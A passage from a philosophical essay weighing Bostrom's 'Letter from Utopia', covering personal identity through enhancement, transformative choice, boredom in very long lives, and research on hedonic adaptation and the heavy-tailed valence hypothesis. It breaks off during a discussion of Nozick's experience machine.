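Bostrom admits that his argument about cognition relies mostly on his own observation. Musically gifted people seem to him at least as eager to become more musical as people with no ear for music. Another hundred dollars means very little to a millionaire, but a musician doesn't seem to get less out of each further gain in musicality. If gains stay rewarding all the way up the human range, it would be a strange coincidence for them to become worthless just above it. That seems right, but Bostrom notes in a footnote that gifted people may have developed their gifts because they had an unusually strong desire to, in which case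 their enthusiasm didn't come from experiencing those gifts.

Emotional enhancement is harder to define. Everyone would count relief from suicidal depression, but beyond that, what counts depends on what sort of character one admires. Bostrom suspects that there are valuable emotions human brains can't produce, and that we are like children who can't see why adults care so much about romantic love. He also thinks that a differently built mind might be far happier than any human without becoming manic or losing touch with its surroundings. Degrees of pleasure could then guide its behavior as pleasure and pain guide ours, so that touching a hot stove would still feel good, but noticeably less good than not touching it.

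### Whether anyone would survive the change

A wonderful life would not benefit a person who had to cease to exist before it began. Joe Bloggs may agree that Joseph Haydn had the better life. But to become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality, and he would then no longer exist.

Bostrom, who gives this example, thinks becoming posthuman could be different because a person could keep what she has and add to it. He gives seven conditions under which the case for her survival is strongest. She gains capacities without sacrificing old ones, she changes gradually, and she freely and competently chooses each step. She can still use her old abilities from time to time. She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires, she keeps many of her relationships, and the change fits the story she tells about her life. He doesn't think all seven are necessary,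 since people survive emigration and religious conversion, which often don't meet one or two of them.

The philosopher Walter Glannon has argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans couldn't stretch far enough to make it one person's life. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him several centuries, and that better memory would deal with the forgetting. Glannon's reasoning would also imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up, because adults don't remember being two and two-year-olds have no plans for their forties.

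Bostrom's main answer to the objection that greater intelligence or new emotions would destroy a person's identity is also a comparison with growing up. On a loose standard of identity, a baby survives becoming an adult, and a human could survive becoming posthuman. On a strict standard, perhaps neither does, but then losing one's identity can't be so terrible, since nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

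The comparison is helpful, but an adult has more to lose than a baby. She may have a marriage, a vocation and a settled idea of what she wants her life to be, and she may care about these more than about merely surviving. Bostrom concedes that becoming posthuman may be bad for Mr Bloggs if he is deeply committed to Mrs Bloggs and one of the things she wants most is for him not to do it. But Bostrom thinks that few people have commitments like that, and that most could keep their promises better with a longer life and a sharper mind.

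Bostrom rejects the idea that a human can only do well as a human, and that becoming something else would benefit us no more than turning into a rhododendron would benefit a clover. A person can want to be something else, whereas a clover has interests only in the figurative sense that a clock "needs" winding.

If a person wouldn't survive the change, the argument for it becomes an argument for replacing her with a happier being. That could be a gain on the total view but not on a strict person-affecting view. The narrator's plea already depends on the value of creating new happy beings in the case of Utopia's artificial persons, since none of them would be a later stage of anyone alive today.

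### Choosing what nobody can imagine

Suppose that Bloggs would survive. He still has to decide whether to go ahead, and he has no idea what it would be like.

The philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates this difficulty with a one-time chance to become a vampire. In a passage from her book that The Marginalian (2017) quotes, she argues that nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire without becoming one, and so nobody can rationally make the choice by comparing what the two lives would be like. In another telling, Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, adds that all your friends and relatives have already become vampires and say that it's fabulous. (They only drink the blood of humanely farmed animals.)

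The friends' testimony may not settle the question. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) sets out Paul's definition, on which a transformative experience gives a person knowledge she could get in no other way and also changes the standards by which she judges the experience. The friends are judging vampire life by vampire standards, and they might have said the same if the change had simply made them easy to please.

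Bostrom's narrator is in the same position as the vampire friends, and is further handicapped by being fictional. Miah makes fun of this in a postscript. In it, people receive a second letter soon after the letter from Utopia, apparently from the successors of those who sent the first. It says "It's all gone wrong!" and warns everyone to ignore anything titled "Letter from Utopia", which leaves a reader with no way to tell which letter to believe.

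Miah also questions whether Utopia is beyond our imagination, since people could imagine flying long before they could build aeroplanes, as the myth of Icarus shows. But the myth shows only that people can imagine doing something new with the sensations they already have. Someone blind from birth can imagine avoiding a lamp post by sight and still not know what red looks like. Most of the goods the narrator describes are unfamiliar experiences, as seeing red would be for that person.

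Paul's argument rules out choosing by imagining both lives and picking the nicer one. Blackford points out that people make transformative choices all the time, when they have children, join the army or train as doctors. He thinks they manage because they already value some openness to change, including change in their values. Children generally want to become adults even though they dimly sense that adults care about different things.

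Blackford doesn't think this is enough for radical enhancement. A medical student has met doctors and can read about their lives, but nobody has met a posthuman. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard between aspiration, as when someone sets out to become a doctor, and adventure, as when a young American goes to Europe to "find herself". The first people to enhance themselves radically would be on a risky adventure. He concludes that people should approach radical enhancement in moderate steps and take stock after each one, so that there are always people slightly further along to learn from.

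Bostrom's narrator gives similar advice, promising that the change can be as gradual as growing up and that nobody will have to jump off a precipice. Small steps limit the damage from a mistake. They help less if people's standards change along the way, because someone could welcome each step and still end up with a life that would have horrified them at the start.

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, is less worried by this. He says much about the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through all 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about it. That could be because she had learned something or because she had got used to it, and the two may feel the same to her.

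It would be easier to tell them apart if people could come back. In one of Karnofsky's imagined utopias, everybody starts in a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a different kind of world, ranging from today's world without disease and hunger to one of constant pleasure. Before going through a door, a person also chooses a rule for reconsidering. For instance, she might return to the waiting room after ten years, free to go back through the same door or try another. If people regularly returned from the world of pleasure and then chose it again, that would be much stronger evidence than a letter, at least if they came back with their old standards intact.

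### What people might leave behind

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports enhancing people to about the level of the best humans but opposes going far beyond it. Blackford reports that Agar's examples of the top of the human range are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the longevity of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Agar holds that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for one species but not for another, a view he calls species relativism. A posthuman life might then be excellent by posthuman standards but a bad exchange by human ones, and he thinks humans should choose by human standards.

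People might lose their culture. Jamie Bronstein (2010), reviewing Agar's book *Humanity's End*, agrees with him that Bostrom has little basis for expecting posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics. Bronstein observes that chimpanzees are close relatives of ours, but few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair.

Bostrom replies that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs. This isn't conclusive, since Schoenberg and his listeners were all human. But the chimpanzee comparison is unfair for another reason: no human remembers being a chimpanzee and enjoying the lice, whereas someone who changed gradually would remember loving Haydn. She might come to feel about Haydn as adults feel about their favourite picture books, which they seldom read alone but often enjoy reading to a child. That would be a loss, though people put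 up with similar losses when they grow up.

Blackford challenges the relativism itself. He agrees with Agar that no values bind us objectively, but he doubts that humans share a set of values rich enough to settle the matter. Having human values is also different from valuing staying human, and the values people do share may favour enhancement, because people in many societies are frustrated by their limits and want longer, healthier lives.

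Agar also predicts that people who didn't age would become terrified of accidents, because they would have so much more life to lose. The life-extension researcher Aubrey de Grey expects this too and admits he is afraid of driving. Blackford wonders whether this fear is peculiar to de Grey.

Agar and Bostrom disagree partly about the burden of proof. According to Bronstein, Agar thinks defenders of radical enhancement must show that the outcomes they favour are very probable and that people can avoid the bad ones, such as posthumans treating ordinary humans as mere means. Bostrom doesn't try to meet that demand in his 2008 paper, and couldn't, because he argues only that becoming posthuman *could* be very good and assumes a society that suits its posthuman members. Both could be right, since it might be unwise to attempt the change any time soon even if it could go wonderfully. The narrator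 says something close to this about paradise-engineering.

Miah worries about losing something more ordinary, the kind of hardship that comes with raising a child. He distinguishes this from the hardship of lifelong kidney stones, which nobody should seek out. Most of his own hardships have been like raising a child, and he would like to keep them. Bostrom briefly answers a related objection, that vulnerability and dependence can help people grow, by saying that a posthuman could be vulnerable and dependent too. So a parent in Utopia might still have sleepless nights. It is less clear that they would matter in the same way if she could switch off her tiredness whenever she liked, which is a question more about purpose than pleasure.

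### Three hundred years at the age of forty-two

Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, takes an elixir that keeps her at age 42. Three hundred years later, she can no longer bear her boredom. The philosopher Bernard Williams used her story in 1973 to argue that an endless life would eventually become unbearable.

Williams's argument depends on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to be alive. Wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up is such a desire, whereas someone who wants dinner may want it only on the assumption that she will be alive this evening. Williams thinks categorical desires give life its point. If someone lives long enough and her character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to a person of that character. If her character keeps changing so that new things come to matter, it is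 doubtful whether the later person is still her, or whether her present hopes give her any stake in that person's life.

Hauskeller (2021) acknowledges in *When Death Comes Too Late* that most critics have rejected the argument. Blackford collects several replies. Martha Nussbaum suggests that the fear of boredom may reflect Williams's temperament more than the nature of immortality. Richard Momeyer argues that the world is too varied for anyone to run out of new experiences, and that repetition needn't be boring anyway. Desires for food and sex, for example, return after they are satisfied. Momeyer adds that we shouldn't assume these desires would fade with age, since the people in question wouldn't be ageing.

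The point about dinner is true but doesn't quite answer Williams, because wanting dinner again isn't obviously a reason to go on living. The variety of the world is the better reply. How long that variety would last for someone depends on the person and on whether she can grow. Bostrom says an extremely long life would need continuing mental growth to avoid becoming static or repetitive. In Williams's terms, he is choosing the life in which character changes, so he needs his account of how a person can change a great deal and remain herself.

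Gorman defends a weaker conclusion than Williams's: some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Losing that bet would be dreadful for someone who could never die. But Bostrom points out that the capacity for a very long life is compatible with the capacity to die at any age one chooses, so a person who got bored could end their life. The narrator of the Letter isn't immortal either, and describes death as the darkness that "ultimately surrounds all life". If people could choose when to die, the tedium of endless life would give them a reason to die eventually, but no reason to do so at eighty.

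A mature civilisation could also give people the unusual psychology they need, for example by removing their capacity for boredom. Peer did this, and his example is the reason to be wary of it.

### Why utopias sound unappealing

Even someone who accepts all of these replies may never have read about a utopia she would want to live in. Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, thinks the difficulty of describing utopias helps explain this. Utopias tend to sound dull, because people get much of life's meaning and most of its humor from conflict and difficulty. They also tend to sound homogeneous, because a writer can't easily describe many different ways of living and so describes one. And they tend to sound alien, because people are attached to many details of their present lives that no writer would think to include.

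One of his examples is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day, choose their own jobs and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. Each feature sounds like an improvement, but when he put them together, he pictured fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it was all for.

Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people about utopias, some from books and some he made up. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The most popular let people do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with others. One he built around government did very badly, although the respondents leaned heavily left. Single features did much better than whole utopias: "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all averaged 4.5 or more.

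He infers that good futures are hard to describe, not that they are impossible. The survey is consistent with that, but also with the possibility that people would really lose something in each of these worlds and that the respondents noticed. The most popular single features are all absences of something bad, so they show that people agree about what to remove but give little guidance about what the narrator calls the upside. The winning description may not have won because of freedom alone, since it also described everyone as feeling happy and fulfilled and having strong friendships.

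The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a different complaint, that most utopias are too small. He calls a vision of utopia *concrete* if it describes daily life in familiar terms. One of his friends, for example, hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Bostrom, who imagined great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing unlimited bananas as an advantage. The apes would have been right about the bananas but missed nearly everything else that humans gained.

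Carlsmith calls a utopia *sublime* when people describe it by emphasising how far it exceeds their understanding. That avoids the bananas, but a vision with no details gives people nothing to want, as when a preacher promises eternal union with God and adds that finite minds can't comprehend it. Carlsmith considers the Letter the best example of the sublime kind, because Bostrom gives readers a starting point in their own best moments and points further in the same direction. Karnofsky also counts the Letter among the more abstract utopias, which he finds escape the usual objections but are hard to picture.

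Carlsmith has considered how he might be wrong. He doubts that the range of possible experience is small, because a slight change in brain chemistry can greatly alter a person's mood. If the sublime picture exaggerates how good the future could be, he expects the reason to be that humans can't value things so different in depth and intensity from what they have now. In that case, the range of possible experience would still be vast, but most of it would not be good for humans.

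## How far present experience falls short of what is physically possible

Carlsmith thinks the range of possible experience is probably vast. People who agree with him may believe any of three things, and evidence for one of them may do little to support the others:

- *Existing brains could feel much better more of the time.* An anxious man might spend most of his days in the mood he now has on his best ones.
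- *Redesigned brains could exceed any human peak.* After some change to his brain, the same man might feel better than anyone ever has.
- *Some physically possible mind could exceed both.* A mind built from scratch, perhaps without neurons, might have experiences that no modified human brain could produce.

The narrator of the Letter moves from a reader's best moments to joys beyond all human feeling in about a page, so it is easy to miss how many steps lie between them.

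### Better moods for existing brains

People get used to good things, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. *Subjective functions* (2025) lists some standard examples. In a well-known 1978 study, lottery winners were no happier in general than other people and took less pleasure in mundane events. A favourite food becomes less pleasant as someone keeps eating it. In a gambling experiment, how people said they felt depended heavily on whether recent results had exceeded their expectations. Since expectations rise after good results, results can't keep exceeding them for long.

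Adaptation is often incomplete, which leaves room for better circumstances to improve people's mood permanently. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* (2024) quotes work by Diener and colleagues, who found that people adapted fully to marriage but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) reports that other research found lasting effects of marriage too, and adds that people's usual levels of wellbeing differ, can change and are mostly above neutral. Adaptation may also depend on the kind of event. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to recover from misfortunes they played no part in, while a divorce or a lost job can lower their satisfaction for longer.

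Much of this research measures life satisfaction, a judgement about one's life that can differ from how one feels at a given moment. Still, adaptation is how brains happen to respond to events. No law of physics requires it, and a civilisation with fine control over brains might be able to weaken it.

Stable differences between people are better evidence that a brain can sustain a higher baseline of wellbeing. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* (2018) cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies, with more than 30,000 twins, in which genetic differences accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in wellbeing. Genes also seem to explain most of its stability over time. The 40 per cent is an average, and Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, found estimates from 0 to 64 per cent.

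Mood can change even though it is heritable. In *Stability and Change in Genetic and Environmental Influences on Well-Being*, Haworth, Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave 750 adolescent twins a ten-week online programme that included kindness and gratitude tasks, and their wellbeing improved. But the gains from present methods tend to be small. The review *From happiness to meaning* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations for programmes that aim to make people happier, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 61st percentile.

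*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger departure from the norm. A 66-year-old woman seen by doctors in Inverness needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had also felt no pain from a badly worn hip, and Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic.

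She is missing a stretch of DNA close to the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. She also carries a common variant in the gene that weakens the enzyme. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four people tested for comparison.

Her condition had drawbacks. She often noticed a burn only after smelling her own flesh burning, and she frequently forgot words mid-sentence. She is also only one person, although her son, who has the missing DNA but not the variant, feels less pain than most people. Drugs that block the same enzyme had failed in clinical trials.

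Her case shows that a human brain can work fairly well for decades with very little pain or fear. Living that way would be an enormous improvement for many people, since chronic pain affects up to half of UK adults, according to *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023). But a score of zero for anxiety doesn't show that someone feels joy. There is good evidence that existing brains could suffer much less, but weaker evidence that they could be delighted most of the time.

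### Feelings that steer behaviour

The usual argument that redesigned brains could exceed any human peak starts from evolution. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse writes in *The science of well-being* (2005) that "We were not designed for happiness", or for unhappiness. He regards happiness as part of a mechanism that regulates behaviour. Nesse and Ellsworth explain in *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders* (2009) that bad feelings are useful in situations that threaten survival or reproduction. An animal that stayed blissful for a month after one good meal might not look for another. If natural selection shaped feelings to steer behaviour, the best human feelings would be the best that any brain could have only by coincidence.

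Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested part of this idea on simulated agents that learned by trial and error. Each agent learned from an internal reward of roughly this form:

internal reward = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − expectation) + *w*₃(*r* − aspiration)

Here *r* is the reward the task gave, and the weights *w* set how much each part counts. The first part makes an agent learn from the reward it gets, and the other two make it also learn from whether the result beat its expectation and whether it reached a fixed standard. Agents with the extra parts learned faster and did better in a wide range of environments, partly because a low internal reward led them to try other actions. They were also less happy, if happiness is the internal reward. They did badly when the standard was too high or the options were too similar.

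This makes it more believable that restlessness was useful to our ancestors. It doesn't show that human restlessness evolved for this reason, and the researchers had to assume what an agent's happiness consisted of. A designer could also make an agent explore without lowering its reward.

The evolutionary argument gives no reason to think that evolution has kept everyone miserable. In *Happiness as a Signal of Good Fit with Human Nature* (Cato Unbound, 2007), the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven agrees that nature has no incentive to keep people happy, but thinks that feelings guide them towards meeting their needs. People whose needs are met may therefore feel good much of the time, which fits the finding that most people's usual mood is above neutral.

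It also doesn't tell us how much better a brain could feel. Farmers didn't breed carthorses for speed. Breeders who wanted speed got much faster horses, but nobody could have worked out how much faster by studying a carthorse.

A theory of valence might set a limit that no breeder could pass. In *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (2013), the valence of a state is the rate at which "free energy" falls, where free energy is, very roughly, the mismatch between what a brain predicts and what it senses. Falling mismatch feels good, rising mismatch feels bad, and a steady state is neutral. Adding up the valence over a whole life then gives

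total valence = mismatch at the start − mismatch at the end

Because the mismatch can fall only a limited amount, the theory implies that the good and bad feelings in a long life would almost cancel out, and that no mind could have lasting bliss. This is hard to reconcile with the many people who feel better than neutral year after year. The theory seems more likely to describe one source of good feeling than all of them.

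### The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that people can have them often enough for this to matter in practice. They contrast this with "constrained valence", the view that the most intense experiences are at most ten times as intense as the mildest, or that more intense ones are too rare to matter. People who treat a 0–10 happiness scale as a literal measurement seem to tacitly assume constrained valence.

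A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values turn up much more often than they would on a bell curve. Wealth is like this and height isn't. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest five tests of whether experiences are like wealth:

- Ask people to compare their most intense experience with their mildest. Most people with varied lives should put the ratio above 100.
- Ask them to compare both with an average experience. The most intense should exceed the average by a larger factor than the average exceeds the mildest.
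- Ask how many times as intense their most extreme experience was as their second most extreme. The ratio should be well above 1.
- Check whether a heavy-tailed distribution fits the answers better than a bell curve does.
- Ask directly about the mildest and most intense experiences people can imagine.

To compare the top two experiences and check the distribution, they paid 110 people $1.75 each in 2019 to complete a survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences and scored each from 0 to 10 on a slider. They also wrote how many times better or worse their top experience was than the second.

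Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discarded 13 responses that were probably from bots or people who weren't trying, which left 97 adults aged 21 to 64. After removing unclear and inconsistent answers, they had 77 usable ratios each for pleasure and pain. They also analysed larger samples of 95 and 91, reading the unclear answers in whatever way was worst for their hypothesis.

The median ratio was 2 in all four samples, so at least half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. In the smaller samples, at least three-quarters gave a ratio of 1.5 or more. A few answers as high as 99 and 50 raised the averages to 6.0 for pleasure and 5.6 for pain.

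From a ratio of 2, they reason that about six equal steps would cover a hundredfold range, though six doublings make only 64 and it would take nearly seven. That seems very few steps between a nice cup of tea and the birth of a child. But the steps may not be equal. One would expect an unusually large gap between the top two experiences of a lifetime, and the next few pleasures down may be nearly the same.

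For the other test, they simulated 1,000 people who each remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. They drew the experiences either from a bell curve or from a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail, and calculated the ratio between each person's top two. The lognormal ratios resembled the real answers more closely in every case.

This support is weaker than it looks. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy rescaled all the ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so they tested the shape of the answers and not their size. That shape may also come from the way people use numbers. Someone who wants to say that one heartbreak was much worse than another may write "5 times" or "50 times" without a definite ratio in mind, and a few such answers produce a long tail regardless of what anyone felt. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge the risk of exaggeration and recommend a larger survey with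 questions that test for it, as well as diaries that record experiences nearer the time.

They also answer several objections. One is that intense feelings probably take energy, so natural selection would have made them only just strong enough to do their job. They reply that the brain may need spare range for the rare occasions when many good or bad things happen at once. If the objection were right, it would help the case for redesigned brains, because a brain with a better energy supply than our ancestors had might be able to feel much more.

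### Can anyone measure how good something feels?

Saying that one pleasure is twice as great as another requires a ratio scale, which has a real zero and meaningful ratios. Length is measured on such a scale, but 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point at which water freezes. For pleasure, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy put zero where there is no pleasure at all, which most people can probably recognise. It is harder to say what would make one pleasure exactly twice as great as another.

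Their thought experiment starts with someone who feels no pain and adds tiny amounts of it until she notices a difference. That counts as one step, and the process repeats until she can't notice any further change. If people's capacity for pain is greater, there will be more steps, so the range of human feeling doesn't depend only on how someone draws the scale.

The steps may not be equal. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy allow that people might notice a change in pain only when it grows by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 10, a pain a hundred times as intense as the mildest is only about 48 steps above it, since 1.1⁴⁸ ≈ 97. Counting steps and asking for ratios would then give very different numbers for the same person, and the thought experiment gives no basis for choosing between them.

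Respondents may not use one scale consistently. On pleasure, 88 per cent of them wrote down a larger ratio between two experiences than their slider scores implied, and on pain 86 per cent did. A person might score two experiences 10 and 8 and then call the better one three times as good. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the scale has a "kink": people use it more or less evenly up to about 8 and squeeze everything above that into the last two points. That would explain the mismatch, but so would exaggeration in the written answers.

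All of this assumes that different pleasures belong on one scale. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen grants that intuitions conflict, but argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. The biology looks more complicated, since *Functionality versus dimensionality in psychological taxonomies, and a puzzle of emotional valence* (2018) describes valence as the joint product of many neural and chemical systems, none of which produces good or bad feelings by itself. These systems could still produce a single quantity together, as many bids produce a single price. The question is harder to settle because researchers often define valence poorly and measure it inconsistently, as Walle and Dukes (2023) complain in *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence*.

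A more intense experience also isn't always a more valuable one. A roller coaster can be more intense than dinner with an old friend without feeling any better. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy let respondents decide what sort of intensity to consider, so some may have thought of thrills and others of joy. For later research, they propose a survey about trade-offs, which would come closer to measuring value. It might ask how many fairly pleasant days someone would let become bland in exchange for one more day as good as the best of their life.

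### One life on two scales

The choice of scale matters a great deal. Suppose a woman's life contains 400,000 waking hours, or about 70 years' worth, and she scores each hour from 0 to 10. For simplicity, none of the hours feels worse than neutral.

On the linear scale, the value of an hour equals its score. The heavy-tailed scale gives the same values up to 8, but each point above 8 multiplies the value by ten, so an hour at 9 is worth 80 and an hour at 10 is worth 800. This tenfold increase per point is steeper than the minimum that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose.

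| Score | Hours in her life | Value on the linear scale | Value on the heavy-tailed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| 5 | 90,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| 8 | 9,900 | 79,200 | 79,200 |
| 9 | 90 | 810 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 1,430,110 | 1,444,400 |

Her ten best hours account for 0.007 per cent of the value of her life on the linear scale and 0.55 per cent on the heavy-tailed one. The second share is about eighty times larger but still tiny, because she has too few such hours. On either scale, most of the value of her life lies in ordinary afternoons.

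The two scales differ much more about what she is missing. If every hour could be as good as her best ones, her life would be 2.8 times as good on the linear scale and more than 220 times as good on the heavy-tailed scale. Someone who reads her scores linearly will think that she is already a good part of the way to the best life her brain could give her. If the heavy-tailed reading is right, she has hardly started. (Neither calculation shows that her brain could keep it up, and hedonic adaptation is a reason to doubt that it could without some alteration.)

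### Russell's hours and Dostoevsky's seconds

If her ten best hours held half the value of her life, each would be worth about 48,000 of her ordinary hours. Some people have described experiences in similar terms. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that love brought him such ecstasy that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. They also quote Fyodor Dostoevsky, who said that one could give up ten years of life, and perhaps all of it, for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy.

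Taken literally, these remarks imply large ratios between the value of ecstatic and ordinary time. A man with forty years ahead of him has more than 230,000 waking hours. If he would trade them all for three hours of ecstasy, each of the three is worth about 78,000 ordinary hours to him. Ten years contain about 315 million seconds, so if Dostoevsky's "few" seconds were five, each was worth some 63 million ordinary ones. The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis requires a ratio of only a hundred.

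MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the quotes are probably "hyperbole", and doubt that either man would really have chosen to die ten years earlier to have the experience again. They still think the remarks reflect how extreme the experiences were, and cite them, along with the survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, as evidence that the best experiences are far better than most others.

The passages do support that, but we can't learn from them how much better. Nobody offered either man the exchange. An ecstatic experience may include a conviction that nothing else matters, and someone who remembers that conviction may report it as if it measured how good the experience was. Even a sincere willingness to trade would show what Russell cared about, which may not have been pleasure alone, since he was describing love.

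### From a wide range to a high ceiling

Even if the strongest human pleasures are a hundred or more times as intense as the weakest, they could still be as intense as any brain can produce. We can't infer how much more intense pleasure could be from the size of the human range, whether wide or narrow.

The survey offers a little evidence about whether people have reached the limit of what their brains can feel. If many had, their best experiences should cluster just below that limit, and the ratio between the top two should be close to 1. For most respondents it wasn't, so if their answers can be taken at face value, most of them have probably not reached their own limit. This suggests that existing brains could do better, but it has little bearing on what a redesigned brain could feel.

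The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2022) defends a much lower ceiling. He argues that no experience feels better than one that is completely undisturbed, meaning free from pain, boredom, worry, loneliness, unpleasant wanting and any feeling that something ought to be better. Epicurus held a similar view. Critics often use food as a counterexample. One argues that someone who is warm, full and not thirsty surely feels better when she then greatly enjoys a piece of chocolate.

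Knutsson answers that she may not have been undisturbed before eating the chocolate. She could have been slightly bored or had a faint craving, and the chocolate took her mind off it. He claims only that such counterexamples don't refute the view, and he is right that it is hard to refute, partly because a defender can always suggest another unnoticed disturbance. His view also fits poorly with the finding, which Carruthers reports, that the brain processes positive and negative valence in largely distinct networks. If pleasure were only the absence of disturbance, one would expect it to correspond to reduced activity in a single network.

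If Knutsson is right, no mind, not even one with a redesigned brain, could feel better than a perfectly calm human. Most people's present lives would still fall short of that calm, perhaps by a lot, and technology could help to close the gap.

### Minds that aren't human

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Russell and Dostoevsky had remarkably similar brains, and wonder what more complex and more interconnected minds might feel. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that beings could be produced that each feel more pleasure and pain than humans can, and Knutsson (2017) chose not to dispute this in *Reply to Shulman's "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?"*. Nobody has observed such a being, so the case that one is possible depends on what consciousness requires, and people who study consciousness disagree about that.

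Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that the right pattern of computation is enough for conscious experience. If that is true, a mind doesn't have to fit inside a skull, run on the energy in a few meals a day or work at the speed of nerve cells. Its designers could choose from every pattern of computation a human brain can produce and an enormous number of others.

If consciousness instead needs something that only living tissue has, a computer would feel nothing, even if it acted happy. Only biological minds, such as a brain grown far larger than any skull could hold, could then have better experiences than the best human ones. That might still leave a lot of room for improvement, but far less than if designers could use any material.

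Even if computers can be conscious, a bigger or faster mind wouldn't necessarily have better experiences. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast has more experience in an hour, but each moment may feel the same as before. A mind with a thousand times as many parts might feel one immense pleasure, or only the same pleasure as a small mind.

How far present experience falls short depends partly on what makes a feeling intense. If valence is a representation of value, as Carruthers holds, an engineer could presumably make a mind represent its situation as a million times better by storing a larger number, but it seems doubtful that the mind would feel a million times better. Intensity might instead depend on how completely a feeling takes over the mind. On the slider that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy gave their respondents, a pain scored 8 if it was so intense that it was hard to think of anything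 else. Humans can already be completely absorbed in a pain or a joy, so on this view their strongest feelings may already be as intense as any mind's could be.

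## Whether good experiences are all that makes a life good

Hedonism is the view that only the pleasantness of experiences makes a life go well. Suppose an engineer could build a mind that felt better at every moment than any human has ever felt. If hedonism is true, that mind would have a better life than anyone so far, but if other things matter too, it might be missing a great deal. The best-known argument against hedonism concerns a machine that gives people whatever experiences they choose.

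### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Every two years she would come out briefly to choose more experiences from a large library, but inside the tank she would believe everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in for life.

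He expected them to refuse and suggested some reasons. People want to write the novel, not just feel as if they were writing it. They want to be a certain sort of person, and nobody could say whether someone who had spent years in the tank was brave or kind. Many also hope for contact with a reality deeper than anything humans could construct.

It takes several premises to get from this refusal to the conclusion that hedonism is false:

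1. If hedonism is true, anyone who would enjoy life more in the machine would be better off there.
2. Most reasonable people would still refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people in this way is that it really is good for them.
5. So contact with reality can make a life better without adding any pleasure, and hedonism is false.

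The argument isn't a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that although most people value wealth, someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. A hedonist can also agree that people refuse the machine but look for a better explanation of why.

In 1989 Nozick added an example without a machine. He asked readers to imagine a happy life for their child that depended entirely on deception. The child grows up proud of her art, but the critics and her friends only pretend to admire it. Her husband has secret affairs, her own children detest her, and she never finds out. Few parents would wish for this, however pleasant it felt to her. She enjoys feeling loved because she thinks she is loved, and she wants that belief to be true.

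### Leaving a machine instead of entering one

People often prefer things to stay as they are, even when a change would be better for them. Psychologists call this status quo bias. It might explain why readers refuse Nozick's machine. If so, people who had always lived in such a machine should be just as reluctant to leave.

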